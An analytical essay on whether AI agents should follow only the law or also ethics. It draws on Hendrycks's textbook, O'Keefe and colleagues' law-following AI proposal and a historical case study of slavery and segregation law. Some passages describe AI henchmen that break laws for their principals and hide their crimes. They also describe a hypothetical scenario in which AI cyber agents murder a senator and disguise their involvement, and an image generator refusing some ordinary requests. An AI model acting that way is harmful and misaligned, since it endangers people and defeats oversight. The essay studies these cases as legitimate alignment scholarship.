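# Slavery, segregation and the argument that AI should do more than obey the law

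## Hendrycks's argument that obeying the law is not enough

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer for a user, such as searching the web, writing and running software, sending messages and dealing with other people online. Because they act, their designers have to decide which rules they should obey when a user asks for something harmful. Some requests are easy to classify because the act is a crime almost everywhere. Others are harder, such as a request to dox a stranger by collecting their address from public records and posting it where angry people will see it, which US law often permits.

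In AI research, alignment means making an AI system act within norms or goals that people have set for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article proposing that AI agents refuse illegal acts, distinguishes three kinds of alignment. An intent-aligned agent does what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wants, whether good or bad. A value-aligned agent serves its principal within ethical limits, which the developer usually chooses. A law-aligned agent serves its principal within legal limits.

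Suppose a landlord wants elderly tenants to give up cheap leases and tells an AI agent to forge their signatures. An intent-aligned agent would do it, but a law-aligned agent would refuse, as would almost any value-aligned agent. If the landlord instead asks for a slanted letter that stays just inside consumer law, the law-aligned agent would write it. The value-aligned agent might decline, depending on what its developer thought about such letters. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system will reliably meet any of these targets, which is a separate problem from choosing among them.

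Law-only AI is a simple design in which an agent does whatever its user wants unless the act is illegal, with no other ethical constraints. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that it would be inadequate in his university textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). His chapter on ethics opens with a list of popular answers to what AIs should do, such as what you tell them, what is fair, what a democratic process decides, and what would make people happy. Many readers will agree with most of the list, but he points out that many of the items are incompatible. Law is the first candidate he examines in detail.

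### The case for law

Hendrycks starts with the law's advantages, chiefly its legitimacy. In a democracy, citizens vote on laws directly or through representatives, and they can campaign, protest and vote to change laws they dislike. The laws in force at any given time won't match what citizens value, but citizens helped make them. Ethics has no comparable procedure. A developer who wants an ethical AI must pick a moral theory or decide how much weight to give several, and Hendrycks expects either choice to cause more controversy than simply following the law. But someone has to interpret a law before applying it, and he regards the law as legitimate only when the interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. Human judges might therefore have to remain part of the process, however well an AI interprets statutes.

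Law is also broad, and generations of people have made, enforced and interpreted it. It therefore records what has worked for many of them, and one can treat it as an approximation of their values. But legislators wrote it for human beings. For example, American law makes it a crime to knowingly possess a biological agent intended for use as a weapon, and it is unclear whether an AI can know or intend anything. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) cites Hendrycks on this difficulty and adds that complying with existing law may not be enough, because some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale.

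The remaining advantage concerns language, which Hendrycks explains using the distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule has an objective trigger and a fixed consequence, such as a $200 fine for anyone who drives faster than 70 miles an hour. The judge has little to interpret, so the lawmaker can predict how courts will apply it. But the rule penalizes a driver who speeds up for a moment to avoid hitting a pedestrian, and it does not penalize one who takes a blind bend at exactly the limit. A standard would instead fine anyone who drives unreasonably, in proportion to the danger. This would treat both drivers correctly, but it would let judges substitute their own opinions for the lawmaker's. Legal systems use rules and standards together, which makes legal language less vague than "do the right thing" and less brittle than computer code.

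This matters for AI because an instruction can go wrong in two ways. The system may take it too literally. Hendrycks repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to develop a cure for cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. The system may also understand the instruction but look for a loophole, as taxpayers have long done. Specific rules, such as a requirement that every generated image carry a digital watermark, help against misreading, while standards help against loopholes. As an example of a standard, he cites the British rule against "abusive" tax arrangements. He thinks large language models have made crude misreadings less likely, since they respond to the ordinary meaning of a sentence roughly as a human speaker would, though attackers could still exploit rare quirks in how the models represent a concept.

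### Where the law leaves people free

The first of Hendrycks's three objections applies even if no laws are wicked. Law is a set of constraints, and it leaves large parts of life uncovered, sometimes by oversight and often on purpose. Hendrycks calls the deliberate gaps "zones of discretion". Examples include a government's economic policy and the content of most private contracts. Lawmakers set limits in these zones, but they leave room for choice and avoid making the law too burdensome.

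Hendrycks's main example is the duty to rescue. In the United States, people are legally required to rescue only those for whom they have a special responsibility, such as a spouse or an employee. It is legal to leave a stranger in danger, even when one could help without risk or effort. This may do little harm among humans, because most people have a conscience and would help anyway. An AI that only followed the law would have no conscience, and it might also be better placed to help than any human bystander.

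A law-only AI still serves its user, so it would rescue the stranger if the user wanted that. But obeying the law still leaves a large gap when the user is indifferent, absent or ill-disposed. Hendrycks also describes cases in which the AI does active harm without breaking any law. It could recommend damaging economic policies, trick people into contracts they will regret, or pursue harmful but legal business practices. The landlord's letter is the same kind of case. Legislators could leave such conduct alone partly because they were writing laws for people, whose consciences and reputations restrain them, and an artificial agent may have neither.

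### Immoral law and unrepresentative law

The historical argument appears in a short passage headed "Immoral Law". Hendrycks claims that a law can be immoral even if it was made legitimately and judges interpret it correctly. Democratic majorities can pass laws that many of their fellow citizens think immoral at the time, or that later generations will. His examples are the legalisation of wars later regretted, legal slavery, legal discrimination on the basis of race and gender, and "various other controversial laws" that people later judged wrong. He names no statute, court or country there. He also doesn't distinguish laws that allowed private persons to do wrong from laws that ordered people to take part.

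He also argues that the law often changes well after the public changes its mind on a moral question. He thinks this delay could be especially harmful with AI, which can create new legal problems quickly. This is a different problem from slavery that a majority approves of, where the law matches public opinion and both are wrong. One can object to the delay without claiming to know better than the public, because the public already holds the view that the law has yet to adopt.

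Hendrycks cites a single work for the delay, John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022). The choice is surprising because Nay mainly advocates using law to guide AI. In his account, lawmaking and legal interpretation turn opaque human values into directives that a machine can use. Hendrycks does not estimate how long the delay lasts or how often it occurs. The claim is plausible, but the passage contains little evidence for it.

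He adds that the boundaries of the law are often surprising, because legislators tend to deal with current issues. During the Vietnam War, for example, an American publisher legally released the *Anarchist's Cookbook*, which gave detailed instructions for making drugs and explosives and sold millions of copies. He concludes that an AI bound only by one country's fallible laws could behave in ways that most of the world would consider immoral.

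His last objection is that law may represent people poorly. Many judges and lawyers would rather insulate it from shifts in the electorate's moral views than have it mirror public opinion. If law does represent people poorly, somebody might devise a better way of collecting a population's values, though Hendrycks doesn't claim to have one. He says surveys and citizens' assemblies work for particular questions but can't summarise a whole population's values across everything the law covers. Defenders of law can accept most of this. *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information* (2025) concedes that law reflects the history of political power within a society, but still recommends democratically made law as the target of alignment, arguing that nothing else encapsulates the values of the governed as democratically. This is the weakest of Hendrycks's three arguments against relying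 on law, because he grants that law may still be the best available summary of a population's values.

In Section 6.2, Hendrycks also warns against replacing law with a few moral axioms. The first of novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A surgical robot treating an infected limb would break that law whether it amputated or waited. Hendrycks takes this as a sign that ethics for machines can't be a short list of rules.

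### The argument in steps

Hendrycks doesn't set out the passage on immoral law as a formal argument, but it has this structure:

1. Legitimate law has authorised grave wrongs.
2. Present or future law may do so too.
3. An AI with no norm beyond the law and its user's wishes would take part in such wrongs.
4. So AI needs ethics as well as law.

He supports the first premise with examples but does not develop them. Few readers will dispute that slavery was a grave wrong, but he also assumes that the laws upholding it were legitimate. His own account of legitimacy makes this less obvious, because he grounds legitimacy in citizens having a say, and enslaved people had none. A critic could reply that slave law was never legitimate in this sense, so the example counts only against undemocratic law. A similar reply applies to the discrimination examples wherever the people discriminated against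 could not vote.

The second premise has more support, because law lags behind opinion and AI may raise new legal questions quickly. It is also a modest claim, only that law may go wrong again. O'Keefe and colleagues, who want AI to follow the law, accept this in a footnote, writing that many immoral acts are legal, often rightly so, and that the law sometimes compels immoral acts.

Hendrycks argues for the third premise only indirectly, through the case of the stranger in danger. The premise almost follows from the definition of law-only AI, but the user's wishes matter when the law permits a wrong without requiring it. The AI then takes part if its user wants it to, whereas it takes part in a wrong the law requires even if its user would rather not.

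The step to the conclusion is the most important part of the argument and the least defended. It assumes that an AI given ethics as well as law will recognise unjust laws more often than it mistakes just laws for unjust ones. The history of slavery shows that law can fail, but it does not show that adding a particular ethics would do better, because people also defended slavery on moral grounds. Hendrycks observes a few pages earlier that ethics has no built-in method of democratic agreement.

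### Law as a baseline, and a moral parliament

Hendrycks writes that AI systems must follow the law as a baseline, and that developers must also find ways to make them meet the demands of ethics. At the end of the chapter he repeats that obeying the law is the least one should require, since it would at least rule out acts such as murder and theft. To deal with immoral laws, he suggests training AI systems to respect the ethical perspectives of the people their actions affect. This would include people who are not citizens, such as foreigners and, in the historical case, the enslaved.

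When the law only permits a wrong, an AI can follow both the law and ethics by declining to commit it. When the law requires the wrong, the AI cannot follow both, and Hendrycks gives no rule for which should prevail.

People also disagree about ethics, and for uncertain cases he recommends a moral parliament, an idea from philosophy that Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, among others, have developed. In his example, a murderer asks a man called Alex where Alex's friend Jordan is. Alex is unsure which moral theory is true. He gives 60% credence to utilitarianism, under which the rightness of an act depends on its effect on everyone's wellbeing, and which here favours lying. He gives 30% to deontology, under which some acts, including this lie, are wrong whatever their results. He gives the other 10% to contractarianism, which bases morality on what people would agree to and mildly favours the lie.

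Alex could just follow the theory he finds likeliest, and lie. That ignores how strongly the other theories object. He could instead score the lie under each theory and weight the scores by credence. With scores of +500, −1000 and +100 the sum is

0.6 × 500 + 0.3 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 100 = 300 − 300 + 10 = +10,

which narrowly favours lying. But the scores are close to arbitrary, and a theory that regards lying as infinitely bad would swamp the sum however little Alex believed it.

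In a moral parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to Alex's credence in it, here 60, 30 and 10. The delegates bargain and then vote. The utilitarians would always win under ordinary majority rule, so Hendrycks favours proportional chances voting, in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the vote. If nobody changes sides, Alex has a 70% chance of lying and a 30% chance of telling the truth. Every bloc risks an outcome it hates, so each has a reason to seek a compromise, such as withholding the truth without lying.

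To guide an AI system, other AIs could serve as delegates, each trained to argue for one theory, and the system would follow the result of their vote. Delegates could also represent groups of people, such as residents, commuters and environmentalists in a decision about public transport. Hendrycks sees several advantages: people could read transcripts of the negotiations, no single theory could dominate the decision, and the membership could change as moral views change. He calls the scheme speculative and admits that choosing the theories and their weights would be contentious.

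When a law is unjust, the outcome depends almost entirely on how the seats are allotted. If a developer in a slaveholding society had allotted them according to voters' opinions, defenders of slavery might have held most of them. Allotting seats to everyone affected would have included the enslaved. Even then, under proportional chances voting, a bloc that had a tenth of the votes and refused every compromise would keep a one in ten chance of getting its way, which is high when the decision is whether to return a person to an owner.

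## The case for AI that follows the law

A developer who allots the seats in a moral parliament has a good deal of power over what the AI does. O'Keefe and colleagues distrust that power, which is one reason they would rather align AI agents to law. But they worry more about agents limited only by their user's wishes.

The proposal is called law-following AI, or LFAI. Such an agent is loyal, meaning it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and on the principal's instructions, but it refuses to break the law in doing so. The law works as a side constraint. The agent doesn't get its goals from the law, and it doesn't weigh a possible fine against the principal's gains. If a company asks it to raise profits, it looks for the best lawful plan.

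### Loyal agents and henchmen

An AI henchman, as they use the term, is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever this serves its principal. It would still obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, because getting caught would hurt the principal more than the violation would help. But it would break a law for its principal if it expected to get away with it.

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI henchmen could be more effective criminals than people. An AI agent has no prison sentence to bargain down, so it has little reason to betray its principal to the police. The principal could erase its memory. The agent could also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. Most people would not want such an agent, but many might not mind one that cut a few corners for them. Every legal limit also reduces what an agent can do for its principal.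 O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect a market for AI henchmen unless there are rules against them.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which a person treats legal rules as a guide to conduct and not just as a way to predict penalties. A henchman resembles the bad man, while a law-following AI should behave like someone who takes Hart's view, whether or not it has any mental states. A person can take that view without thinking the rules are morally good, so an agent could reliably follow an unjust law without its developer having taught it to approve of that law.

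Earlier legal scholars imagined engineers translating statutes into computer code one rule at a time, and many doubted this could work. Language models can read the statutes directly. O'Keefe and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, applied legal rules correctly to given facts 82% of the time, although language models recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. Those scores are now old, but the argument relied more on the trend in scores than on how high they were.

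The proposal would also change the law, which does not currently impose duties on AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties and can breach them but need not have rights. The only historical precedent they name for duties without rights is slavery. They mention it in a footnote, for completeness, and reject the slave codes as a model for anything. The historical argument raises the separate problem of whether an AI should obey laws like those codes.

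### Why they worry most about government

In one of the article's two invented scenarios, set in 2032, President Palmer is in danger of losing an election to Senator Stephens and would rather face his running mate. Through one of her AI advisers, which can pass orders down the military chain of command, she secretly tells a team of AI agents specialising in cyber operations to kill Stephens. The agents learn from his travel plans that his self-driving campaign bus will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan. They hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board, and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers to hide their involvement.

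The order is illegal as murder and under the laws of war, even if a court later finds the president immune from prosecution. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey it and could go to prison for carrying it out. The threat of punishment does not restrain the AI agents, but a law-following AI (LFAI) would refuse because the act is illegal.

Punishment also gives victims some redress. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system running the prison did the same thing, he would have no person to sue. The state might be immune, and the medical staff would have acted in good faith on a forged note.

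The same weakness could help someone seize power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues see this possibility of refusal as a significant safeguard against tyranny, and replacing these people with AI henchmen would remove much of it. They doubt that keeping AI agents out of government altogether is wise, because agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones, and rival states might use agents anyway. They would rather require anyone deploying an agent in a sensitive government job to show beforehand that it follows the law.

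This is a strong argument against henchmen but a weaker one for agents constrained only by law. LFAI restores the safeguard only against illegal orders, while human officials can also refuse orders that are lawful but wrong. A ruler who controlled the legislature could therefore gain a law-following agent's cooperation by changing the law first, and constitutional limits would stop only some of those changes.

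O'Keefe and colleagues also expect law-following AI to make law enforcement cheaper. If AI agents obey the law on their own, the state needs fewer investigators and has less reason to intrude on people's privacy. But this would also make unjust laws cheaper to enforce.

### Why law and not a company's values

The case for AI that follows the law rests on problems with two alternatives. Intent-alignment, or making AI do what its users intend, is not enough because some users intend harm. Value-alignment could address this by having AI act on its developer's values, but O'Keefe and colleagues object that those values become controversial when they override users' lawful requests.

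Their main example is the image generator in Google's Gemini. In early 2024, it drew racially diverse people when users asked for German soldiers from 1943. It also refused to draw a white couple, although it would draw couples of other races. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and many critics thought the results reflected its employees' politics.

The episode is mixed evidence about values. Google said it had not intended these results, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept in a footnote that this is plausible. If so, the company partly failed to make the system do what it wanted, and a company that wanted its AI to follow the law could fail in the same way. Research that has repeatedly found the political views chatbots express to be closest to the centre left supports O'Keefe and colleagues better. Critics on the left have complained about other biases. Whichever complaint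 is right, a small group of unelected people is making choices for a very large number of users.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. An American bill must pass bodies elected by different groups of voters, so it usually needs wide support. Courts can strike down laws that violate constitutional rights, and independent judges interpret the rest.

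Law also has practical advantages. Lawyers largely agree that law is found in the constitution, statutes, regulations and decided cases, while people who disagree about ethics often have no such common sources. Legal rules are usually clearer than moral maxims, and the validity of a legal argument is easier to check. If the parties still disagree, a court can settle the matter, and ethics has no equivalent of a court. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that law-alignment, not value-alignment, should be the primary focus when an AI needs more than intent-alignment.

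That comparison is persuasive for a company operating in a working democracy. But most of these advantages are about how a society settles disagreements. They give people who lose a vote a reason to accept the result, but much less reason to think it right, and they offer little to people who had no vote. Clarity can even make an unjust law worse. For example, an agent might be able to interpret a vague statute on returning escaped slaves mercifully, but not a precise one.

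### What they concede about unjust law

O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following AIs to be somewhat more angelic than many humans, but they do not think that following the law would make an agent good. In a footnote, they concede that the law can compel immoral acts. They give the mild example that everyone can think of a government programme they consider immoral to support with their taxes. An AI agent that drew up the papers for the sale of a person would be taking part more directly than a taxpayer, who is one of millions funding a programme.

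They also count failing to act as a violation of law when the law imposes a duty to act. An LFAI would therefore have to obey laws that require conduct as well as laws that forbid it, and could not always escape an unjust law by doing nothing.

Their most important concession is about the proposal's scope. They say they are not claiming that law-alignment will always be satisfactory by itself, that it should be the only constraint beyond intent-alignment, or that AI agents should do no moral reasoning of their own. An agent built on their plan could follow the law and still decline to write the landlord's slanted letter to elderly tenants.

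They also do not ask for obedience to every law. They care much more that agents do not commit murder, and that agents working for a government follow the constitution, than that agents never jaywalk. They have not settled which laws agents should have to follow. They would consider letting an agent take some legal risks, partly because they think legal systems need some disobedience to develop. But choosing laws by importance does not exclude unjust ones, which may be among the most important a country has. The US Constitution, for example, protected slavery until 1865.

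O'Keefe and colleagues cite Section 6.2 of Hendrycks's textbook, which discusses law, as supporting their case, and list it among AI safety work that proposes aligning AI to a broad set of laws. They quote his view that democratic lawmaking is usually legitimate and his warning that following the law isn't a perfect solution, because human decision-makers would still have to interpret it. Neither quotation concerns immoral law. They also thank him for comments. They differ from him mostly in emphasis, since he wants developers to work on ethics as well, while they want more of the research to go into law. They leave open how rigorously an agent should obey the law, and so also what it should do when the law commands a grave wrong.

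### How much other proposals ask of law

Jeffrey Johnston's *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as an earlier proposal, relies on law more than they do. Johnston argues that effective legal systems are the best way to address AI safety, and he regards democratic law and a society's ethical consensus as essentially equivalent. If they were, an AI would hardly need a separate ethical constraint.

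Slavery is a problem for this view whether or not voters approved of it. If they did, the consensus was wrong, and if they did not, the law did not reflect the consensus. Johnston thinks democratic law should reflect the agreement of a significant majority of the people it affects, so he could reply that slavery laws failed this standard because enslaved people had no say in them. But that reply defends law as it ought to be made, and an AI has to act under the statutes in force. Johnston also wants those statutes to improve continually, but this does not help an AI that has to act before they improve.

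In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) makes an economic argument for a position close to law-only AI. He argues that firms seeking profit will design robots to avoid legal liability and will pay little attention to puzzles such as the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. His model is Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because he wants to avoid its penalties. Much of this is a forecast about firms, and the legality of slavery does not refute it. A firm selling robots in a slave society might well have designed them to avoid liability to slaveholders.

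But Casey also tells engineers to leave these matters to lawyers, and the historical argument can be made against that advice. His robot is not quite an LFAI either. It obeys because disobedience would cost its maker money, which makes it closer to a henchman. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, the legal scholar Jack Boeglin (2026) criticises the essay on other grounds, arguing that legal reasoning itself depends on norms outside the law and that AI systems should be able to weigh ethical considerations beyond the law.

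*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* relies less on law. Its lead authors are the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Nicholas Caputo, and Cullen O'Keefe and Boeglin also contributed. Kolt, Caputo and their co-authors call legal alignment a lower bound, meaning that it is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. They value law partly because the public can take part in making it and because officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. Law also has methods for weighing conflicting values, which they find largely missing from the principles that AI companies write.

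They say a robustly aligned AI system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and that AI systems which never resisted the law could create other, perhaps harder, problems. They are less sure about cases such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They also warn that if AI systems chose which laws to follow, the law could become less certain and apply less equally, and the rule of law could erode. They suggest aligning AI with international human rights as one possible response.

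The paper's answer on slavery does not fit easily with the idea that obeying the law is a lower bound. If obeying the law is necessary, an AI that refuses to obey a slave law falls below that bound. The two positions are consistent only if some laws don't count towards it. The paper does specify rules that come from legitimate institutions and processes, but somebody would still have to decide which laws meet that condition.

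### Reforming the law for everyone

Boeglin wants developers to use law as a coach that teaches AI how to behave, and not only as an umpire that penalises bad behaviour. An AI agent asked to book a hotel room would learn from agency law to serve the user rather than pick a worse room that pays its developer a higher commission. Contract law would help it interpret a vague request, and criminal law would stop it from blackmailing the hotelier for a discount. Boeglin thinks lawyers agree about legality much more than people agree about ethics. His partial evidence is that American appeals courts affirm more than 90% of the trial court decisions they review. That figure probably overstates the agreement, since appeals courts often defer to trial judges.

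He concedes that legal change can lag behind social change and that some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex, and he is concerned that AI could absorb their values. But he argues that if the law is flawed, people should reform it for everyone. He sees no clear reason to give AI different rules from the ones people impose on themselves. Some norms have to guide AI, and he thinks almost any alternative to law would be less workable and less legitimate.

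Comparing the law with the alternatives strengthens the case for AI that follows the law, since people defended slavery on moral grounds too. Anyone who wants AI to follow a better standard has to say what that standard is and who will choose it.

The appeal to reform is much weaker, because it offers nothing to people whom the law harms in the meantime. If repeal takes thirty years, AI agents that obey the law will take part in the wrong until then. Voters who benefit from the law have little reason to repeal it quickly, and its victims may have no vote. O'Keefe and colleagues praise the need for wide support in American lawmaking, but repealing a statute takes another statute, so this requirement protects bad laws as well as good ones and can delay repeal.

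Boeglin's point about equal rules also proves less than he needs. If AI should follow the rules that people impose on themselves, those include moral rules as well as laws. A clerk in a slave state could process the papers, resign or deliberately lose the file. Losing a file affects one case, while a widely used AI system that refuses to follow a law could affect thousands at once. That is a good reason for caution about AI disobedience, but it has nothing to do with whether reform is coming.

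In discussing overregulation, he accepts that an AI need not follow every law and suggests that it concentrate on laws that carry meaningful penalties and are regularly enforced. The AI could then ignore minor regulations, but it would still have to follow a harshly enforced slave law. Where the law leaves a question open, one option he considers is for the AI to defer to the ethical views of its principal, who in the historical case might be a slaveholder.

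The historical argument therefore counts against Johnston's position if he means the law as it stands, and against Casey's if one reads his forecast as advice. It does not count against *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which already gives slavery as a case where AI should not comply. Nor does it count against the main proposals of O'Keefe and colleagues and Boeglin, which allow ethical constraints in addition to law. But it does weaken some of their arguments. The legitimacy argument gives an agent no way to distinguish a slave code from any other validly enacted statute, and the promise of reform does not settle what the agent should do before the reform comes.

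## What the law of slavery and segregation permitted, required and forbade

The slavery and discrimination laws that Hendrycks has in mind permitted some acts, required others and forbade others. The law allowed a planter in Georgia to own people but did not require it. A federal marshal in Boston had to arrest runaways, and a neighbour who hid one committed a crime. An AI that always obeyed the law could have declined to work for the planter, but it would have had to help the marshal and could not have helped the runaway.

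### The statutes

The laws of the slave states let people buy, sell, hire out and bequeath other people, and left owners largely free to use violence against them. In 1829 North Carolina's highest court overturned the conviction of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman from her owner and shot her as she ran away from him. In *Justice Accused at 45*, Levinson and Graber (2022) regard that judgment, *State v. Mann*, as the bluntest account of what enslavement meant in law. The judgment did not require anyone to own or shoot people, but the slave states did conscript many white men into patrols that caught enslaved people travelling without a pass.

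The U.S. Congress imposed similar duties in the free states with the *Fugitive Slave Act* of 1850. A slaveholder could seize a suspected runaway there and bring the person before a commissioner, an official whom a federal court had given some of a magistrate's powers. The commissioner held a quick hearing and could rely on written statements from the slaveholder's home state. The accused could not testify. If the commissioner issued a certificate, no court could interfere with the removal.

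The claimant paid the commissioner $10 for issuing a certificate and $5 for refusing one, so the commissioner earned more by sending people into slavery. *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* (2011) records that George T. Curtis, a commissioner in Boston, ruled the arrangement acceptable as long as the commissioner did not take the higher fee.

Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, marshals and their deputies had to carry out warrants, and one who refused faced a $1,000 fine, payable to the claimant. If a prisoner escaped, the marshal owed the claimant the full value of that person's labour, even if he had not helped in the escape. Officers could call on bystanders, and the Act "commanded" all good citizens to assist when asked, though it set no separate penalty for a bystander who simply declined.

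Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone who knowingly obstructed an arrest, attempted a rescue, hid a fugitive or helped one escape, "directly or indirectly", faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. The offender also owed the claimant $1,000 in damages for each fugitive lost.

Segregation law placed similar duties on private businesses. The *Louisiana Railway Accommodations Act* of 1890, usually called the Separate Car Act, required railways to provide "equal but separate" coaches or compartments for white and Black passengers. Train officers had to assign each passenger by race. A passenger who insisted on sitting in a coach reserved for the other race could be fined $25 or jailed for up to twenty days, and so could an officer who insisted on putting a passenger there. Conductors who failed to enforce the Act risked fines of $25 to $50 for each offence, and company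 directors $100 to $500. The Act exempted street railways and nurses looking after children of the other race.

Arkansas passed a similar law the next year, with the same range of fines for companies and railway officers, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Separate Coach Law of 1891*. Railway companies could not legally seat everyone together in either state, even if they wanted to. In 1892 Homer Plessy, a man of mixed race, boarded a whites-only car in New Orleans to challenge Louisiana's law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, so conductors still had to separate passengers.

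### Judges who opposed slavery and enforced it

Some of the people who applied these laws thought them wrong. *Justice Accused* (1975), by the legal scholar Robert Cover, is a history of antislavery judges before the Civil War, mainly Joseph Story and John McLean of the US Supreme Court, Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts and Joseph Swan of Ohio. These judges had moral objections to slavery and a duty to follow the law, which makes them a useful comparison for an AI that has moral views and the same duty.

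In *Justice Accused*, Cover found that judges who faced a conflict between law and morality "almost uniformly applied the legal rules" (quoted in VQR's review). Story told a friend in 1842 that he had always opposed slavery but took his standard of duty as a judge from the Constitution. That year he wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania*, which upheld the 1793 fugitive slave law. He argued that the Union could not have formed without the constitutional clause on returning fugitives. In 1853 McLean enforced the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 because, he said, judges must look only to the law, and ignoring it would overturn the social compact.

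Ely (1975), in a review of *Justice Accused*, lists four main reasons the judges gave for enforcing slave law. They said that an orderly society depended on respecting constitutional limits, that other branches of government had authority over slavery, that the Union was at stake, and that a judge had sworn to support the Constitution. Most of these reasons could apply to an AI whose developer had told it to respect legal institutions, and they don't depend on thinking that slavery is acceptable.

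Abolitionist lawyers disagreed about what such a judge should do. Followers of William Lloyd Garrison accepted that the law bound him and concluded that he should resign. Others argued that a statute contrary to natural law was invalid, so he could free the fugitive and remain a judge. Ely points out that resigning would have spared the judge from enforcing the law without helping the fugitive, and that neither theory won any support among the judges.

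Ely also doubts that all four judges opposed slavery strongly enough to test Cover's argument. In 1842 Story wrote to a senator from Georgia suggesting that federal commissioners help administer the fugitive slave laws, as the 1850 Act later had them do. McLean wanted to be president and may have been protecting his chances. If Ely is right, Cover's judges are weaker evidence that duty overrides conscience, but they show another way ethics can fail. Levinson and Graber write that Story regarded slaveholders as people who were wrong about slavery in good faith and could be bargained with. An AI could likewise judge slavery wrong but give that wrong too little weight against national unity.

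The law also left judges more discretion than they usually admitted. In 1834 a court in the District of Columbia freed a woman because her owner had listed her only as "Jo", when Maryland law required importers to list each slave's name and sex. *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* argues more broadly that neutral legal principles supported ruling either way on whether the 1850 Act was constitutional. Critics of the Act argued that it gave commissioners powers that the Constitution reserves for judges with secure tenure, and denied the accused a jury. The paper also argues that leading antislavery judges upheld the Act partly because they thought it necessary to preserve the Union. If so, some of the blame that Hendrycks's argument puts on law belongs to the people who interpreted it.

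### A thought experiment: Boston in 1851

Suppose AI agents existed in Boston in 1851 and had the same legal duties as people. A Georgia slaveholder visiting the city asks an agent to keep his plantation's accounts, which record the people he owns and their prices. A marshal demands that a local merchant's agent help him find a runaway. The runaway asks another agent for a safe route to Canada and explains why he needs it.

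| Request | Law-only AI | Law-following AI | AI with law as a baseline plus ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the slaveholder's accounts | Keeps them | Keeps them, unless its developer has added an ethical constraint | Declines, which is legal |
| Help the marshal | Helps | Helps, if the Act is among the laws it must follow | Law requires help and ethics forbids it |
| Give the fugitive a route | Refuses | Refuses, if the Act is among the laws it must follow | Law forbids help and ethics supports it |

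Adding ethical constraints to legal ones resolves the first case. Massachusetts courts had ended slavery in the state in the 1780s, but it was still legal there to keep books for a Georgia plantation. No law required this work, so an agent with ethical constraints could legally refuse it unless it had already contracted to do it.

The marshal's demand is a harder case. Even if the merchant detested slavery, a law-only AI would help the marshal, and so would a law-following AI that had to obey the Act. If AI concentrated on laws with meaningful penalties, as Boeglin suggests, the merchant's agent might be free to refuse, because the Act set no penalty for a reluctant bystander, but an agent working as a deputy marshal would not, because a deputy could be fined $1,000.

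An agent can obey the law by doing nothing for the fugitive. It might also lawfully give him directions to Montreal if it did not know why he wanted them, because the Act punished only people who acted "knowingly and willingly". But he has explained his situation, so helping him would be a crime. As with the marshal, the agent needs a rule for whether law or ethics takes priority, which Hendrycks leaves out. It could put law first, as Cover's judges did, and refuse to help. Putting ethics first would give the man a better chance of reaching Canada, but only if the agent's ethics are good.

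A law-following agent would also have to decide whether the Act was valid. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would rule, partly because an agent that trusted its own reasoning might reach radically unorthodox conclusions. In Boston the prediction would have been easy by mid-April 1851, because Shaw's court had upheld the Act and refused to free Thomas Sims, whom the slaveholder James Potter had claimed. An agent that reasoned for itself might have agreed with Sims's lawyers that the Act was unconstitutional, and could then have helped him in the belief that it was following the law. So the method of interpretation could matter as much as the decision to follow the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still treat that method as an open question, including whether an agent should go by a law's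 text or its purpose.

Relying on courts would also give individual judges great power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest that panels of judges, chosen at random from around the country, settle disputes about the law governing these agents. This would limit the influence of any one judge's unusual views, but it would not have helped Sims much, because a national panel in 1851 could easily have included judges from slave states.

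In February 1851 a crowd in Boston rescued another man, Shadrach Minkins, from the courthouse, and he escaped to Canada. If the city had been full of AI agents that obeyed the Act, such a rescue would have been harder to plan and the fugitive easier to find.

### Laws made without their victims

Enslaved people could not vote, but the Constitution counted three-fifths of each state's enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. This increased slaveholders' political power by giving slave states more seats and more votes for president. Those states therefore had more influence in the Congress that passed the 1850 Act than their free populations justified. This supports the objection that slave law was never legitimate by Hendrycks's standard, and weakens any defence of the Act as democratic.

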